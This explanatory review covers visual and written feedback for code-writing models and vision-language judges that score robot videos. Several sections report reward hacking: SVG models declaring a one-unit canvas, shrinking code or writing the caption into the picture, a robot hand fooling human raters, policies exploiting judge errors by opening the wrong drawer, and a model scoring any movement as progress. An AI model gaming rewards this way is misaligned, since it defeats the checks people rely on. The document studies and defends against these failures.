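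Fu and colleagues also tested CaP-Agent0 on two household tasks in which a simulated wheeled robot has to find and pick up an object. They counted separately how often the robot came within a metre of the object and how often it finished the task. The table compares CaP-Agent0 with a program that Gemini 3 Pro wrote in one go and one written by human experts, over 25 trials each.

| Task | Program | Reached the object | Picked it up |
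|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Single program | 18 | 6 |
| Radio | CaP-Agent0 | 20 | 14 |
| Radio | Human experts | 22 | 9 |
| Soda can | Single program | 13 | 8 |
| Soda can | CaP-Agent0 | 21 | 18 |
| Soda can | Human experts | 20 | 18 |

Counting how often the robot reached the object, as well as how often it picked it up, helps show where CaP-Agent0 improved on the single program. CaP-Agent0 reached the radio only slightly more often than the single program but picked it up more than twice as often. The robot tended to drive so close that the radio left its field of view, and CaP-Agent0 could back up for a better look. With the soda can, most of the improvement came from finding the can. CaP-Agent0 could also try a new grasp after knocking it over.

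Feedback explains only part of these gains. CaP-Agent0 also has a library of nine helper functions, which Gemini 3 Pro assembled from earlier successful programs, and it combines nine candidate programs at each turn. The human-written programs were fixed scripts, so they were not revised after a failure.

### Failure analysis compared with a list of failures

*D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested written feedback in a different setting. It used ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated household manipulation benchmark, with 50 starting positions for each. Gemini 3.7 Flash received the initial state and wrote a list of up to 40 commands, such as moving the hand to a given point or closing the gripper. The robot carried out the whole list without looking at anything along the way. Unlike in CaP-X, every attempt restarted from the same starting position, and the program had no camera functions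 whose results it could print.

The model had up to 25 attempts at each of the 500 starting positions, under three conditions:

| What the model saw of earlier attempts | Starting positions solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.4% |
| Its earlier programs, each with pass or fail | 40.6% |
| The same, plus a written failure analysis | 51.4% |

Two more calls to Gemini 3.7 Flash produced the analysis. The first described 16 frames from the video without access to the robot's instruction. The second compared this description with the instruction, estimated the progress in each frame, explained the failure and suggested a correction. The method's full name is Describe and Assess, and it is mainly a way of scoring videos. Gemini 3.7 Flash also wrote the programs, so the benefit did not come from a stronger model's help, though it may have in M3.

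The history of programs, each marked pass or fail, added 29.2 percentage points, nearly three quarters of the total improvement. The written failure analysis added another 10.8 points.

The history probably helped mainly by keeping the model from repeating itself. A starting position counts as solved once any attempt succeeds, so until then every program in its history has failed and the pass-or-fail labels are all the same. The history still shows the model which programs did not work, so it can try something else. Without it, the model may write nearly the same program repeatedly.

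Memmel and colleagues do not state how many attempts each of the three percentages is based on. If the figure without history comes from a single attempt, part of the 29.2-point difference is due to the additional attempts. If it comes from all 25, the difference is due to the history. This uncertainty does not affect the comparison between the two versions with history, as long as both had the same number of attempts.

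Memmel and colleagues report *p* = 0.00076 for that comparison, which means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. An ordinary test that treats every starting position as independent gives almost the same value for 257 and 203 successes out of 500. But the positions belong to only ten tasks, and a useful hint about a drawer probably helps with most of that drawer's 50 starting positions. The 54 additional successes are only slightly more than the number of starting positions in one task. The effect may well be real, but the evidence that it would extend to other tasks is weaker than the *p*-value implies.

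The test also doesn't fully separate the effect of words from that of numbers, because the analysis includes an estimate of progress for every frame. These estimates could help the model locate the mistake even without an explanation, as in the hidden-sequence example. Testing a version with only the progress estimates would show how much the explanations add.

In a real-robot example from the same work, two arms had to turn on a light bulb. The feedback was correct that a gripper had touched the switch without flipping it, and that touching the bulb was unnecessary. It included suggestions to use enough force or the correct motion, and to make sure that the plug was fully in the socket. Such an explanation is much more useful than "failed", but it doesn't establish what to change first, and a camera can't measure how hard the gripper pressed.

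Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions can contain errors and that language is poorly suited to exact distances. This imprecision is a particular drawback for programs that rely on coordinates, since "too high" gives the direction of a correction but not its size. Such feedback can still be enough. After a person told CaP-Agent0 that it had "grasped the apple too high", its next attempt succeeded.

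### Learning from the score through training

A score can also improve the programs a model writes if it is used to update the model's weights. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on the simulator's reward. After 50 rounds of training per task, its success rate in simulation rose from 25% to 80% for lifting a cube, from 4% to 44% for stacking cubes and from 30% to 93% for wiping up a spill. On a real arm, it stacked the cubes in 19 of 25 trials, up from 3.

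Before training, the model's stacking program left out picking up the red cube, so it moved the empty gripper above the green cube and opened it. After training, the program grasped the red cube first and calculated the stacking height from the sizes of both cubes instead of assuming 5 centimetres. One sentence of written feedback could have pointed out the missing step after a single attempt. Training needed many attempts to correct the mistake, but the trained model then wrote the correct sequence without a reminder.

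Fu and colleagues gave the model exact object positions during training. When positions are estimated from camera images, an error in the cube's estimated position can make a correct program fail, and the reward would then penalize good code. A model that sees only pass or fail in its prompt may also rewrite a correct program after such a failure.

### Whether newer models still do worse with images

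The models in CaP-X date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released several stronger generations. The drop from M1 to M2 is therefore specific to the models tested and doesn't show that images lower performance in general. If the alignment gap caused the drop, training on more examples of code together with robot images could narrow or close that gap.

The LIBERO test used a newer model, but none of its conditions showed the planner raw images of its earlier attempts. The results therefore support written analysis over no visual feedback, but they don't show whether the video frames would have worked just as well.

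Models may have become better at reading robot videos, though the evidence is indirect. When Memmel and colleagues asked models to rate videos directly, agreement with the correct ranking rose from 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Describing the video first still improved GPT-6 Astra's ratings, but less than it improved those of smaller models. Rating a video is easier than turning it into working coordinates, so a model could get better at rating and still write worse code with a picture than without one.

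Fu and colleagues have published their code, including a set-up for text descriptions of what changed, so others can repeat the comparison. At the speed of the cube-stacking trials, 700 trials in M3 would take about 22 hours if run one after another. The most useful repeat would test a current model in M1, M2 and M3, use the same model to write the descriptions, and add a condition in which the model receives both the earlier and the current image.

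## Rendered images as feedback for models that write graphics, web pages and CAD

In CaP-X, the camera images that lowered success showed a robot's surroundings, and the model had to infer from them what its program had done. When a language model writes code for a chart, a web page or a machine part, a renderer turns that code into a picture of the product. No gripper blocks the view and nothing slips between runs, so images should be more likely to help here than in robot control.

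### Why code that runs can draw the wrong thing

An interpreter checks only whether it can carry out each instruction, so it accepts "put the legend at the top right" even if the data line also passes through the top right. Whether the legend overlaps the line depends on the data, the font and the canvas size, and the renderer works this out after the model has finished writing. *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (Dong, 2026) lists typical defects, including legends that cover data and text that runs off the edge.

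*VisEditBench* (2026), a test of how well models edit chart code, lists code that runs but does not satisfy the request as one of four recurring failures in a sample of 500 outputs. Websites can also run and still fail to do what was asked. In *WebGen-Agent*, Lu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a version of their website-building system that received only error messages as feedback. The finished site did not start in 4.6% of the test cases, and in another 43.3% it started but failed the test outright.

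### Two drawings with the same pixel error

If a target picture exists, a program can compare the rendered picture with it. Suppose the target is 100 by 100 pixels and shows a black pole and a black box on a white background. The pole is 2 pixels wide and 80 tall, and the box is 20 by 20 pixels and well to the right of the pole.

One program draws everything 2 pixels too far to the right. The pole doesn't overlap its correct position at all, so 160 pixels are wrongly white and 160 are wrongly black. The box has an incorrect strip of 2 by 20 pixels on each side, which adds 80 wrong pixels, for a total of 400. A second program draws the pole perfectly but leaves out the box, which also makes 400 pixels wrong. Most people would accept only the first drawing.

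Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, use a more careful pixel score. They rescale both pictures to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then subtract the mean squared difference from 1. The result equals 2*r* − 1, where *r* is the correlation between the pictures. The table shows both scores for the two drawings and two others, along with the correct answer to a simple question.

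| Drawing | Wrong pixels | Rescaled score | Is there a box beside the pole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything 2 pixels to the right | 400 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Box missing | 400 | 0.05 | No |
| Only the pole 2 pixels to the right | 320 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Pole missing | 160 | 0.68 | No |

Rescaling breaks the tie in favour of the shifted drawing. But a drawing with no pole still gets a better result on both scores than one with the pole 2 pixels out of place, because a misplaced thin line adds twice its area to the error and a missing one adds it only once. Moving the pole from 15 pixels away to 3 pixels away doesn't improve either score. A model trained on such a score could learn to omit any thin line it can't place exactly.

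Rodriguez and colleagues also use a version that extracts the outlines from both pictures, then thickens and blurs them before comparing them. Lines that are a few pixels apart then overlap, so a slightly misplaced line still gets partial credit.

*Feature-based* comparison passes both pictures through neural networks trained on large image collections and compares the lists of numbers they produce. DreamSim, which Rodriguez and colleagues use, combines three such networks. A shift of 2 pixels should change those numbers little, and a missing box should change them more, but the result is still a single number that doesn't show that the box is missing.

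Asking about the box does reveal this, and a model can act on the answer. But the same question does not reveal the shift, which would matter if the pole had to fit a hole. A person or model also has to think of the right question and answer it correctly.

### Training on a similarity score

Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to copy pictures as SVG, a format that stores a drawing as code for lines, shapes and colours. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open vision-language model, to imitate the code paired with 1.7 million pictures, without rendering the code it wrote. In the second stage, the model wrote 64 programs for each of about 16,000 pictures. A renderer drew the results, and reinforcement learning raised a weighted sum of pixel similarity, feature similarity and a score for short code. The model received the target picture as input but never its own drawing, so its only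 feedback from rendering was one number per attempt.

Feedback from that number alone cut the pixel error on 500 difficult drawings from 8.60 to 4.01, and the excess length of the code from about 2,800 tokens (the word fragments that models write) to about 250. GPT-4o, without special training, had an error of 16.92. LIVE, an older program that fits shapes to the image directly, had a lower error of 2.22, but it took about 20 minutes per drawing and produced code about 18,000 tokens too long.

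The choice of similarity score mattered less than having one. In tests with a smaller model, every mix of rewards brought the pixel error down to between 4.5 and 4.9, from 7.48 before reinforcement learning. (The main results give 9.48 for what appears to be the same starting model.)

On icons the model had not trained on, reinforcement learning increased the pixel error from 6.16 to 7.38, but a feature-based score improved from 85 to 90. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to small misalignments of thin black strokes.

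The models also found ways to raise the reward without drawing better:

- **A tiny canvas.** An SVG file declares its own dimensions, and the scoring program rendered the drawing at that size and shrank the target to match. The model learned to declare a canvas of one unit by one. Hardly any detail survives at that size, so a poor drawing matched well. Rodriguez and colleagues stopped this by always rendering at the target's size.
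- **Vanishing code.** The length score was 1 − (max(0, *L* − *L*₀/2)/*L*₀)², where *L* is the length of the model's code and *L*₀ that of the original. Code of the right length earns 0.75, and code half as long earns 1. In some runs the programs shrank until they were useless. Giving this score a small weight at first, and raising it later, solved the problem.
- **Writing the caption.** In a variant that draws from a text description, the reward came partly from CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a caption. The model wrote the description itself into the picture as text. The researchers removed text elements before scoring and added a vision-language model as a second judge.

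Dong tested whether a model learns more if training uses the rendered picture as well as the score. The model writes code for a chart, then processes the same code again with the rendered chart as additional input, which changes the probability it assigns to each token. Training moves the predictions the model makes without the picture towards those it makes with the picture. The effect is strongest for the lines of code that drew a faulty element, such as the call that placed a legend over the data.

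On ChartMimic, a benchmark for reproducing charts, the untrained model scored 67.9, training on a scalar visual reward raised this to 76.2, and Dong's method reached 78.6. The scalar reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement. Dong's method keeps that reward and also traces faults to lines of code, so the further gain of 2.4 points can't be attributed to the picture alone. A version whose second pass used the correct code instead of the picture scored 77.0, so token-by-token correction seems to help whatever its source.

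### Asking questions about a machine part

A designer who describes a new part in words has no target picture to compare with. Alrashedy, Tambwekar and colleagues (2024), in *Generating CAD Code with Vision-Language Models for 3D Designs*, built a method for this case, CADCodeVerify. (CAD, computer-aided design, is the software that engineers use to model parts.) GPT-4 writes a Python program that builds the part, and repairs it if it does not compile. The method then works in four steps:

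1. From the description, GPT-4 writes two to five yes-or-no questions that a correct part should satisfy.
2. It answers them from four views of the rendered part, giving its reasons, and may answer "Unclear".
3. It drops every question with the answer "Yes" and turns the rest into written advice.
4. It revises the program using the advice and the four views.

The researchers tested two rounds of this on 200 objects, each with a written description and a correct model used only for evaluation. Their main measure is the average distance from points on the generated part to the nearest point on the correct one, and vice versa, after scaling both to fit a unit cube. The table compares CADCodeVerify with an earlier method that returns the image without questions, and with a geometry program that reports measurements such as width, volume and number of faces for both the model's part and the correct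 one.

| Feedback to GPT-4 | Median distance | Programs that compile |
|---|---|---|
| None (first version) | 0.155 | 96.0% |
| Image of the part | 0.137 | 91.0% |
| Questions, answers and four views | 0.127 | 96.5% |
| Measurements of both parts | 0.103 | 95.5% |

Feedback from the image alone improved the typical part, but more programs failed to compile. On the objects that models found hardest to program, it cut the compile rate by about 20 points, to 62%. The median distance does not reflect these failures well. Alrashedy and colleagues assign a program that fails to compile the largest possible distance, √3, or about 1.73. Five more failures in every hundred would raise the *mean* distance by about 0.08, more than four times the improvement in the median. An engineer could avoid most of these failures by keeping the previous version whenever the new one fails to compile. A compile check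 is useful for rejecting revisions, even though it provides almost no information about a part's shape.

The questions seem to have made the picture more useful, though CADCodeVerify also provides more views than the image-only method. In an ablation on 100 objects, the median distance was 0.156 for the first versions, 0.153 after revising from the written advice alone, and 0.126 after revising from the advice with the images. In CaP-X, by contrast, a text description without images worked best. One possible reason for the difference is that the advice in CADCodeVerify was often wrong, and GPT-4 could use the images to check it against the part. In a sample the researchers checked, GPT-4 had answered only 64.6% of the questions correctly in the first round and 68.2% in the second.

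But written advice alone did help CodeLlama, a model that cannot accept images. With questions and answers from GPT-4, its median distance fell from 0.224 to 0.185 and its compile rate rose from 67.0% to 73.5%. (With about a third of the programs failing, some of the change in the median comes from the better compile rate.)

Wrong answers occur with diagrams as well as machine parts. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) examined feedback on edits to TikZ code, which is used to draw diagrams. When the feedback was wrong, the checking model had usually described things that were not in the image or misunderstood the instruction. After receiving feedback, the model that wrote the code sometimes left it unchanged or made a change with no visible effect.

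The numerical measurements in the last row of the table worked better than any kind of picture. They come from comparing the part with the correct one, which a designer wouldn't have, so Alrashedy and colleagues treat them as an upper bound. The same measurements helped GPT-4 but hurt CodeLlama, a weaker model, whose distance rose to 0.239 and whose compile rate fell to 60.5%.

A person without access to such measurements gave better feedback than CADCodeVerify's automatic questions. For 50 objects, a person chose the best view and wrote down the exact changes needed, which reduced the median distance from 0.156 to 0.120. CADCodeVerify reduced it to 0.137, about half as much improvement, using a model that is now several generations old.

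Distance is also a crude way to grade the result. Alrashedy and colleagues give the example of a desk with small gaps between its legs and its top, which would be very close to the correct desk by this measure but would fall apart. The question "Do the legs touch the top?" would catch the fault if one of the views shows the gap.

### Screenshots and a test agent for websites

A picture of a website shows its layout but not whether its buttons work. WebGen-Agent therefore collects two kinds of feedback. When a site starts without errors, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B describes a screenshot of the landing page, suggests improvements and scores the page's appearance. Once the coding model judges the appearance satisfactory, a test agent clicks through the site and tries the requested functions. This produces a second score and more suggestions. The loop runs for up to 20 rounds. It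 returns to an earlier version after five errors in a row, and at the end it keeps the version with the best scores.

Lu and colleagues added these parts one at a time, with DeepSeek-V3 writing the code. The benchmark has 101 requests for websites and 647 tests of what the sites should do. Accuracy is the share of tests passed, with half credit for partial success. GPT-4o rates the sites' appearance.

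| Version | Accuracy | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 45.9% | 3.0 |
| Plus screenshots | 46.6% | 3.6 |
| Plus the test agent | 49.9% | 3.4 |
| Plus returning to earlier versions | 51.2% | 3.7 |
| Plus keeping the best version | 52.6% | 3.8 |

Screenshots improved appearance, which they show directly, raising its score by 0.6. Accuracy rose by 0.7 percentage points, or four or five tests out of 647, which could easily be chance. The test agent raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points but slightly worsened appearance, probably because repairs to the functions disturbed the layout.

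The paper's headline result is a much larger gain, from 26.4% accuracy to 51.9% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it compares WebGen-Agent with a different system, Bolt.diy. With DeepSeek-V3, Bolt.diy scores 20.8% and WebGen-Agent scores 52.6%. The version of WebGen-Agent with only error messages already scores 45.9%, so about 25 of the 32 points don't come from screenshots or the test agent.

The benchmark also uses Qwen2.5-VL-32B to run its tests, so feedback from that model could have steered sites towards its mistakes. This is less of a worry because accuracy was almost the same, at 52.1%, when GPT-4o gave the feedback instead. People who checked the scores agreed with 93% to 96% of the screenshot scores and 89% to 93% of the test scores, though they saw the model's score before giving their own.

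Lu and colleagues then trained a small model, adding the scores for how the site looked and what it did into a single reward for each round. This raised the model's accuracy from 38.9% to 45.4%, while using either score alone raised it only to about 40%.

Choosing among versions added 1.4 points of accuracy in WebGen-Agent, but it can have a larger effect. On the chart edits in *VisEditBench*, GPT-4o satisfied 68.0% of requests with an agent that generates several candidates and refines them using feedback. It satisfied 61.9% without the choice among candidates and 59.9% without the refinement. For requests to copy the style of another chart, removing the choice reduced performance more than removing the refinement.

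In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 criticise screenshots of web pages that a 14-billion-parameter model had written for 600 real requests. Another vision-language model rated the pages from 1 to 10. One round of criticism raised the average rating by 6.2% and three rounds raised it by 8.7%, while asking the small model to improve its page without criticism raised it by 1.5%. The study did not test criticism from Claude based on the code alone, so part of the gain may come from the stronger model rather than the screenshots.

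Sansford and colleagues got their headline improvement of 17.8% by keeping the version of each page that the judge rated highest and reporting the same judge's rating. This judge agreed with people on 69.5% of the pairs of pages where people had a clear preference. If the four versions of a page were equally good and the judge's ratings varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.6, the highest of the four ratings would be about 0.6 points above their average. The reported gap is roughly that size, with a best score of 6.17 and an average of 5.53 across all four versions. The real improvement is probably closer to the 8.7% from three rounds, which was measured without selecting versions by score.

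## Models that watch a video and return a score

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms for robots accept only numerical feedback, and they need a score for each of thousands of attempts. In a simulator, a few lines of code can compute these scores from the stored position of every object. Those positions aren't already recorded in a real kitchen, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models that watch a video of each attempt and return a score.

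A model that scores videos is a compromise between rich feedback and a scalar metric, because it takes in the whole attempt but passes only a score to the policy. If the model misinterprets the video, nothing else in the training corrects the mistake, and the policy shifts towards whatever behavior the model scores too highly.

### Four ways to turn a video into a number

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) reports that when models see a video's frames in order and estimate how complete the task is in each one, they return steadily rising percentages for nearly every video, whatever the robot did. The paper's method, GVL (Generative Value Learning), shuffles the frames so that the model has to look at each one. It samples 30 frames, shows the earliest one as an anchor, and asks for a completion percentage for each of the others in random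 order. Without the anchor, the model couldn't tell whether the shuffled frames showed a robot opening a drawer or closing it.

GVL needs a model that writes sensible numbers, and smaller open models are bad at this. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, avoid the problem by not asking for a number. They show the model the video up to time *t* with a statement that the robot completes the task, ask whether the statement is true, and read off the probability that the model's next word is "True":

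*r*ₜ = log *p*("True" | video up to *t*, instruction)

A probability of 1% gives a score of −4.6, and 80% gives −0.2. To draw progress curves, Chen and colleagues rescale the scores within each attempt so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. An attempt whose probability rose only from 0.1% to 1% then ends at 1, just like one that reached 80%, so they use raw scores to compare attempts.

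RoboReward (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) is a model trained specifically for judging. It scores a whole attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). The researchers chose this scale after a test in simulation, where policies learned nearly as well from a model's progress scores as from the true reward, but much worse from a model's pass-or-fail verdicts. Most recordings of robots show successes, so the researchers created failures by pairing a video with an instruction it doesn't satisfy or by cutting a successful video short.

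Robometer, by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, learns from real failures as well. A frame halfway through a successful demonstration can reasonably get the label 50%. There is no such label for a failed attempt, in which the robot may lift the cup, drop it and lift it again. But it is easy to say that the failed attempt is worse than a successful one. Robometer therefore learns progress from demonstrations and also learns to pick the better video from a pair. Its training pairs set:

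- a successful attempt against a failed or less complete one at the same task;
- a video that matches the instruction against one of a different task, which should get zero progress;
- a clip of a successful attempt against the same clip with part of it running backwards.

The finished model estimates progress and the probability of success at every frame.

### Good marks for a judge that counts frames

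Ma and colleagues tested GVL with *value-order correlation*, which compares the order of a judge's scores with the order of the frames. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise throughout the video, as they should for an expert demonstration. GVL has to recover the order from shuffled frames, whereas a judge that receives the frames in order can get a perfect result by counting them.

This makes some impressive figures hard to interpret. On 33 collections of robot videos, TOPReward had an average value-order correlation of 0.87 and GVL 0.22 with the same small model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Chen and colleagues themselves caution that the measure doesn't show whether a judge uses the instruction. Memmel and colleagues, whose written failure analyses helped a robot-programming model, found support for this caution on their own benchmark. Asking a model for the progress in each frame gave the highest value-order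 correlation of the six methods, 0.96, but it was much worse than their method at telling successes from failures.

Labels based on elapsed time cause a related problem. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three judges: one for progress in steps of 0.1, one for whether the task is complete, and one for which of two frames is closer to the goal. The progress judge's average error on unseen videos was 0.302, compared with 0.378 for the untrained model. But if the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven levels, as the training frames are, always answering 0.5 would give a lower average error of 0.27. The judge still turned out to be useful for training a robot, which a constant answer would not be.

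Lee and colleagues give the best argument for testing reward models on recorded videos. They trained policies on three simulated tasks with reward models of varying accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the resulting policy. They then had 22 vision-language models score 2,831 real robot episodes. Their own two models came first and fourth, but no model did well across all the tasks. The correlation is good evidence that very inaccurate reward models produce bad policies, but it doesn't show whether a model with high average accuracy makes a few particular mistakes that a policy could learn to exploit.

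All these tests also measure whether the robot did the task, with little attention to how. A judge could give full marks to a robot that threw a cup, as long as the cup landed upright. In *"Task Success" is not Enough* (2024), Guan and colleagues tested vision-language models as critics of videos where a robot reaches the goal but behaves undesirably. Later judges mostly returned to scoring progress and completion, which are easier to label in bulk.

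### Points for any movement

Memmel and colleagues give an example of a model that scored a video as if the robot were succeeding. They asked GPT-5.3 to score each moment of a video of a robot "unfolding the shirt", when the robot was actually folding it. GPT-5.3 wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1. Any movement raised the score, so a robot that only waved its arm over the shirt would also have scored well.

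They call this confirmation bias and suggest that it comes from training on human feedback, which makes models less likely to contradict a user. That is plausible, but one example can't establish the cause. The model may have chosen a program because it was easier than studying the frames.

Such mistakes hurt training on a real robot. The task was to put the fruit, a banana, in a bowl, but the starting policy kept picking up an ice cream cone and succeeded only 10% of the time. TOPReward gave high scores for picking up either object. After training on those scores, the policy succeeded 5% of the time.

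This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that TOPReward responds to the instruction. They scored every pairing of several videos and instructions, rescaled the grid of scores so that every row and column had the same total, and found that matching pairs scored higher than mismatched ones. But a judge can pass this test by scoring the right object slightly above the wrong one, and still reward the wrong one enough that the policy keeps reaching for it.

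### Describing the video before scoring it

Memmel and colleagues' remedy is Describe and Assess (D&A), the method behind their written failure analyses. The model that describes the video is never given the instruction. Before the description, a separate call uses the instruction and the video to list the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones, so that the describing model has a list of what to mention. The assessing model first writes down what the scene would look like if the task were fully complete, then scores every frame against that standard.

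The assessing model's prompt also forbids substitutions. If the task requires a banana and the description mentions only an ice cream cone, the model must not count the cone as the banana. In the fruit task, D&A gave the cone a score of zero, and the policy's success rate rose from 10% to 100% in about 90 minutes.

To compare judges more widely, Memmel and colleagues recorded a two-armed robot making 54 attempts at 14 tasks, such as spelling a word with blocks and pressing the Enter key. Half of the attempts succeeded. Memmel and colleagues then used the trajectory alignment coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues to measure how well each judge's final scores ranked the attempts. The table also gives the average error on the 1-to-5 marks of the RoboReward benchmark; a lower error is better.

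| Judge | Ranking score, 54 attempts | Average error, RoboReward benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| D&A with GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| D&A with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Robometer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Direct question to the model | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| RoboReward | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| GVL | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| TOPReward | 0.24 | 1.80 |

Ignoring ties, a ranking score of 0.67 means that the judge puts about five pairs in six in the right order. TOPReward's 0.24 means it orders 62% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The test is small, with 54 videos of 14 tasks, and D&A's developers chose the tasks, so the 0.11 gap between D&A and Robometer is less certain than the gap between D&A and TOPReward. Robometer runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, while D&A uses a commercial model in this test.

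D&A's advantage over asking a model directly may shrink as models improve. Memmel and colleagues describe D&A with GPT-6 Astra as the best method on every benchmark, but their appendix shows the same error, 0.63, for asking GPT-5.5 directly at its highest reasoning setting. With Gemini 4 Argon, D&A did no better than asking directly on a third benchmark. Memmel's team suspects that Google had trained Argon on that benchmark's videos, since D&A still helped Argon on the team's own videos.

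### Checking which step helps

An ablation on the third benchmark, which comes from the makers of Robometer, switched the parts of D&A on and off with Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Success standard | Separate description | List of objects | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.486 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.561 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.343 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.546 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.457 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.626 |

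The accompanying text reports gains of 0.18 from the success standard and 0.26 from the full method, but the table gives gains of 0.075 and 0.14. Both figures in the text would fit a starting score of about 0.37 or 0.38, so they may come from an earlier run of the direct question. The versions rank in the same order either way, but the size of the benefit depends on which figures are right.

The table also suggests that bias is not the only problem. Hiding the instruction from the describer made the scores worse until the object list was added, presumably because the description omitted or misnamed important objects. Asking the model to define success first gave about half of the total gain and requires no separate description.

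Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control*, also describe the video before scoring it, but their describer receives both the instruction and the commands the robot carried out. They report almost no false positives in simulated households, so hiding the instruction isn't the only way to avoid wishful scoring. However, they also call their judge conservative, and a judge that rarely gives full marks will have few false positives even if it misses real successes.

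The errors and imprecise distances that limit D&A's written feedback also limit its scores. A score can't reflect anything the description omits, and the method is poorly suited to tasks like the last few millimetres of plugging in a charger. It works better when the scene contains a readable number. In one attempt, the robot had to pour exactly 16 grams of coffee beans and stopped at 14.8. The judge read the weight from the scale and gave the attempt 92%, which is a fair measure of progress but generous for a task that required an exact amount.

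With Gemini 3.1 Pro, D&A took 24 seconds and cost 3.5 cents per attempt. Scoring 5,000 attempts one after another would take about 33 hours and cost $175. The describer also reads the whole video at once, so D&A can't score an attempt in progress. Wu and colleagues' progress judge takes about a third of a second per query, fast enough to use every ten steps during training.

### Training a policy against a judge

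A judge that makes occasional mistakes on recorded videos may make far more once a policy trains on its scores, because training reinforces whatever scores well. This happened with human judges before anyone used vision-language models as judges. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2017 case in which Christiano and colleagues, working with OpenAI, trained a simulated robot hand on people's judgements of whether it was holding an object. The people saw the hand from one camera angle, and it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to grasp the object. The researchers added visual cues to help people judge depth.

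*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on a vision-language model's scores for a nut-assembly task. The scores rose during training, but the policy never succeeded. The vision-language model had often marked the task as successful before it was finished, and the policy learned to produce the moments that triggered this error. The paper proposes using demonstrations to improve the vision-language model's prompt.

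Wu and colleagues compared several judges using the same training procedure. They started from a policy that succeeded in 55.6% of attempts at simulated manipulation tasks.

| Source of the reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Wu and colleagues' progress judge | 58.9% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| RoboReward | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

Training on scores from two of the published judges made the policy worse. The differences in results are small, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the order of judges with similar results means little. Even training on the true reward added only five points. Summing the scores from Wu and colleagues' three judges gave 55.3%, lower than the result from using any one of them alone.

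Their results on real robots show more clearly that a poor judge can make a policy worse. They had a judge score 60 recorded attempts per task, then retrained the policy with more copies of the attempts that scored well. With an untrained Qwen3-VL as the judge, successes at opening a drawer fell from 28 to 11 out of 60. With the trained progress judge, they rose to 37. The untrained model did slightly better on pulling a tissue from a box, where successes rose from 5 to 57, compared with 53 for the trained judge.

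### More successes and more wrong drawers

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a failure that an engineer would not notice from a falling success rate. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained policies on scores from Robometer or RoboReward, or on a signal from the simulator for whether the middle drawer was open, and counted how often each policy failed the task but opened the upper drawer. They also ran some of the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

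| Policy | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Trained on the simulator's test | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

An engineer who watched only the success rate would conclude that Robometer was working. The same engineer might also have checked the judge beforehand and found nothing wrong. If one picks a success and a failure at random, Robometer scores the success higher 85% of the time. For a success and a wrong-drawer failure, the figure is 54%, barely better than a coin toss. But wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17% of all failures before training, and Robometer easily recognises the rest, in which the robot mostly achieves nothing. The average hides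 the weakness:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but a model can tell a drawer task from a different task without knowing which drawer the instruction means. Luo and colleagues recommend training scoring models on examples where the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene.

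### Why the wrong drawer gains from training

The policy opens the wrong drawer more often because the judge, Robometer, scores that mistake well above the average attempt, though slightly below a success. Robometer's average score was 0.61 for wrong drawers, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts.

The argument uses a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If *r* is an attempt's score and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained policy produces each attempt with a probability proportional to its original probability times *e*^(*r*/β). If β is so large that training barely changes the policy, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average.

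A rough calculation shows how this works. The averages above imply that the remaining failures, 68.7% of attempts, scored about 0.18. Give every attempt its group's average score and set β to 0.5:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Weight *e*^(*r*/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23.0% |
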